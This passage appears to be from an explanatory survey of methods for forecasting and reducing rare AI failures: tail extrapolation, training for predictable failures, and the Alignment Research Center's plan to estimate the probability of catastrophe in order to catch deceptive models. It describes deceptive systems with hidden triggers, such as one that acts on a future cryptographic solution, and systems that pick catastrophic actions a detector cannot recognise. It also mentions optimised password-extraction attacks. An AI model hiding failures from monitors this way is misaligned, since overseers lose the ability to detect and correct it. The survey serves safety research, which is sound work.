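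In one of the networks with longer lists, the estimate was many percentage points below the true accuracy, but the two rose together during training. This supports the idea that an inaccurate estimate can still have a useful gradient. It does not yet show that this works for rare violations, because correct answers were common in these experiments. Wu's method also discards the least probable pieces of the distribution, which is where rare violations would be. A version for safety would need to choose which pieces to keep by how dangerous they are as well as how probable.

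### Extrapolating from the worst scores

The estimates above need a formal description of the inputs or access to the network's activations. A simpler approach needs only a graded score for each case, such as the reading of a distance sensor. It measures how quickly cases become rarer towards the highest scores and extrapolates that trend to scores beyond those in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposed such a method for language models, and *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses when it works.

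Suppose a developer has scores for M test cases and wants to forecast the worst score among n cases after release, where n is much larger. Let S(τ) be the probability that a case scores above τ. The method assumes that for high scores

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

so that each additional unit of score makes a case rarer by the same factor. (Here b is the intercept of the line, not the edge.) The method estimates S at the i-th highest test score as i/(M + 1), fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the point where S is 1/n. This gives the forecast −(log n + b)/a. It is not an upper limit, since the worst of n cases exceeds the true score at that point about 63% of the time.

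In the running example, an agent with a distance sensor can use its position relative to the edge as the score. The table shows forecasts from 1,000 episodes at μ = 0 and σ = 1, assuming the ten highest positions have their typical values.

| Edge | True violation probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

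In all three cases, most batches of 1,000 episodes would contain no violation, yet the forecasts differ by large factors. The forecasts are all too high because the logarithm of a Gaussian tail curves downwards. A straight line therefore overstates how often extreme positions occur, and the error grows with distance.

A language model's output probabilities can be used to compute a graded score. For a prompt x, let P(x) be the probability that the model produces a specified harmful output. The score is −log(−log P(x)), which is −3.0 if P is one in a billion, −1.9 if it is one in a thousand and 0.4 if it is one half. Two prompts that both get safe answers can have very different scores. The score can therefore be used when there is no natural distance to a violation, but only if the developer can specify the harmful output in advance and compute its probability.

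Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the tail is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is true of exponential and gamma distributions but not of Gaussian, lognormal or Pareto distributions. The second is that there are enough test cases to represent the tail. If both hold, Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method is biased towards forecasting somewhat too much risk, for nearly any practical number of test cases. This safety margin is larger when the tail thins out faster than an exponential and smaller when the tail is heavier.

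The forecast can be far too low when the test sample misses a rare kind of failure. Suppose the agent's brakes fail once in 10,000 episodes, carrying it 6 units further than usual. With the edge at 5, such an episode ends in a violation 84% of the time, so the true violation probability is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. But 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no brake failure, and therefore no information about the brakes. The ten worst scores in these batches look just as before, and the forecast of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ is about 25 times too low.

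### Training models to have predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum respond to this problem by changing the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly divide a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set and penalise the squared difference between the forecast and actual scores. Both depend on the model's weights, so gradient descent can reduce the difference between them.

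With this loss alone, models often became predictable by getting worse, because raising the risk of many ordinary tasks also makes the actual scores match a forecast that was too high. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block every part of the gradient that would raise a task's risk. When a rare task is worse than the forecast, the remaining direct way to reduce the error is to make the model safer on that task.

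They tested the method in a password game. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters is given a secret password and told never to reveal it, and users try to extract it. Most prompts are hand-written attacks of moderate strength. A few contain character strings that a program has optimised against that particular password, and these are so rare that small test sets almost always miss them. On passwords not seen in training, the method reduced the probability of a leak on the worst prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks achieved the same reduction, but it changed the model's predictions in unrelated conversations more than 100 times as much. The method also reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 20 for ordinary fine-tuning.

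In the second test, an agent crosses a small grid to a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps, so a test set of 100 layouts usually contains none and a deployment set of 2,000 contains about three. The risk score is the agent's regret, the return it loses compared with the best possible policy.

| Training | Gain in average return | Reduction in worst-case regret | Reduction in forecast error | Same, after a simple correction |
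|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.18× | 2.6× | 15× | 26× |
| Forecastability training | 1.27× | 3.5× | 14× | 52× |

The last column includes a two-parameter correction fitted to reduce the remaining forecast error. The grid results are encouraging because the method improved safety and return together, although its forecasting advantage appeared only after the correction.

The training data in both tests contained the rare failures. The held-out passwords and layouts were new, but they came from the same mixture as the training pools, with the same two kinds of task. The method therefore teaches a model to behave predictably on a kind of rare failure that its developers already know how to produce. The experiments don't show what happens when a new kind of failure appears only after release, which is the case that motivates forecasting. A trial with a larger 8-billion-parameter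 model gave the same ranking but a smaller improvement.

### Limiting an extreme quantile during training

Researchers have also used tail fitting in safe reinforcement learning itself. Schwarzer and Niekum describe *Extreme Value Policy Optimization*, by Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), as a method that uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to optimise a policy under a constraint on an extreme quantile of its cost. This constraint concerns the spread of outcomes under one policy, whereas the worst-case forecasts above concern tasks that the model has not yet encountered.

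In the running example, suppose the designer allows one violation in a million episodes. A batch of 1,000 contains no observation that extreme, but the straight line through the ten highest positions puts the one-in-a-million position at 5.4 units beyond μ. If μ rises by one unit, all ten positions and the fitted quantile also rise by one unit, so the quantile's gradient with respect to μ is 1, however far away the edge is. An agent that keeps this quantile at the edge would keep μ 5.4 units short of the edge. Since 4.75 units would be enough, its true violation probability would be about 30 times below the limit.

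The margin for error is smaller than this suggests, because a quantile estimated from a line through ten points can shift by roughly one unit between batches. The approach also needs graded costs, since the quantile of a binary cost is zero once violations are rarer than the limit. If a policy has rare brake failures, the fitted quantile would miss them as easily as a forecast does.

### Can the estimate be trusted?

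The proposal to minimise an estimated probability assumes that the catastrophe detector C can be built. The Alignment Research Center admits that nobody knows how to build one with all the required properties. Its default plan is to use a weaker AI system that developers trust, giving it more time and letting it question the stronger system and run its own experiments. If this detector recognises a catastrophic action only occasionally, the estimate will be too low but can still separate a deceptive system from a harmless one. If the stronger system knows which catastrophic actions the detector can never recognise, the estimate is zero even though the danger remains.

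False alarms can be just as damaging. Suppose a deceptive system causes a catastrophe on one in a trillion inputs, and the detector C mistakes a harmless action for a catastrophe once in a billion. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 1.000 × 10⁻⁹ for a harmless system and 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ for the deceptive one, and no realistic estimator could tell them apart. The Center hopes to make detectors more robust by checking whether an action looked harmless because it was harmless or because the system had selected it to look that way. It had not made this a priority because it thought the estimation problem was more likely to be unsolvable than the problem of building a detector.

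Training a policy to reduce an estimated violation probability can lower the estimate merely by making it less accurate. Consider an estimator that fits a Gaussian to the agent's positions, where going past 5 violates the constraint. For an agent with μ = 0 and σ = 1, it correctly estimates the violation probability as 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose training then produces a policy with σ = 0.5 that jumps to position 6 once in 10,000 episodes. The jumps hardly affect the overall mean and variance, so the estimate falls to about 10⁻²³, while the true violation probability rises to 10⁻⁴, about 350 times its previous value.

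Every estimator has the same weakness in proportion to what it leaves out. Computing such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with logical formulas made of clauses, where a random assignment of true and false satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. In its three-clause example, treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³ = 67%, but 62.5% of assignments satisfy the formula. Assuming independence gives the right answer on average for formulas generated at random, but can be badly wrong for a formula chosen because it has many solutions.

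A trained network resembles the chosen formula, because training selected its weights for their effects. The Center replies that the estimator could follow the training process. It would start from a random network, where simple assumptions hold, and take in all the information that training uses to change the weights. If the model then acquired a deliberate dangerous behaviour, the estimator would have received the information that produced it. In 2024 the Center hoped this would work but had no algorithm for it. Progress since then has been on easier cases. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues in which estimates calculated without samples can beat ordinary sampling on wide networks with random weights, including for low-probability events. No comparable result is available for a large trained model.

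In the meantime, a developer can check an estimate with a method that wasn't used in training. Importance sampling would have a good chance of finding the jumps in the example above. Such a check protects only against errors that a search can reveal, not against the hidden failures that were the reason for using the estimate.

An estimate also holds only for the input distribution used to produce it, and inputs after release may differ. One remedy, which Wu and Hilton suggest as a test for deceptive alignment, is to use a very broad distribution that gives every possible input some probability. But if an input consists of 30 tokens drawn uniformly from the 48,262 in their models' vocabulary, any particular input has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. To detect a model that misbehaves on only one input, the estimator must be sensitive to events this rare, and C must raise false alarms even less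 often. Wu and Hilton therefore say that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so demanding that no model could meet it by accident.

A narrower distribution of realistic inputs makes these numbers less extreme but can omit the inputs that cause the failure. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that fails only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it predicts someone will publish after its release. The developers cannot produce the solution during testing, and they may not know to look for it. The Center concedes that broader distributions and better red teams would not catch every such system. To catch this one, the developers would have to predict its future inputs as well as the system can.
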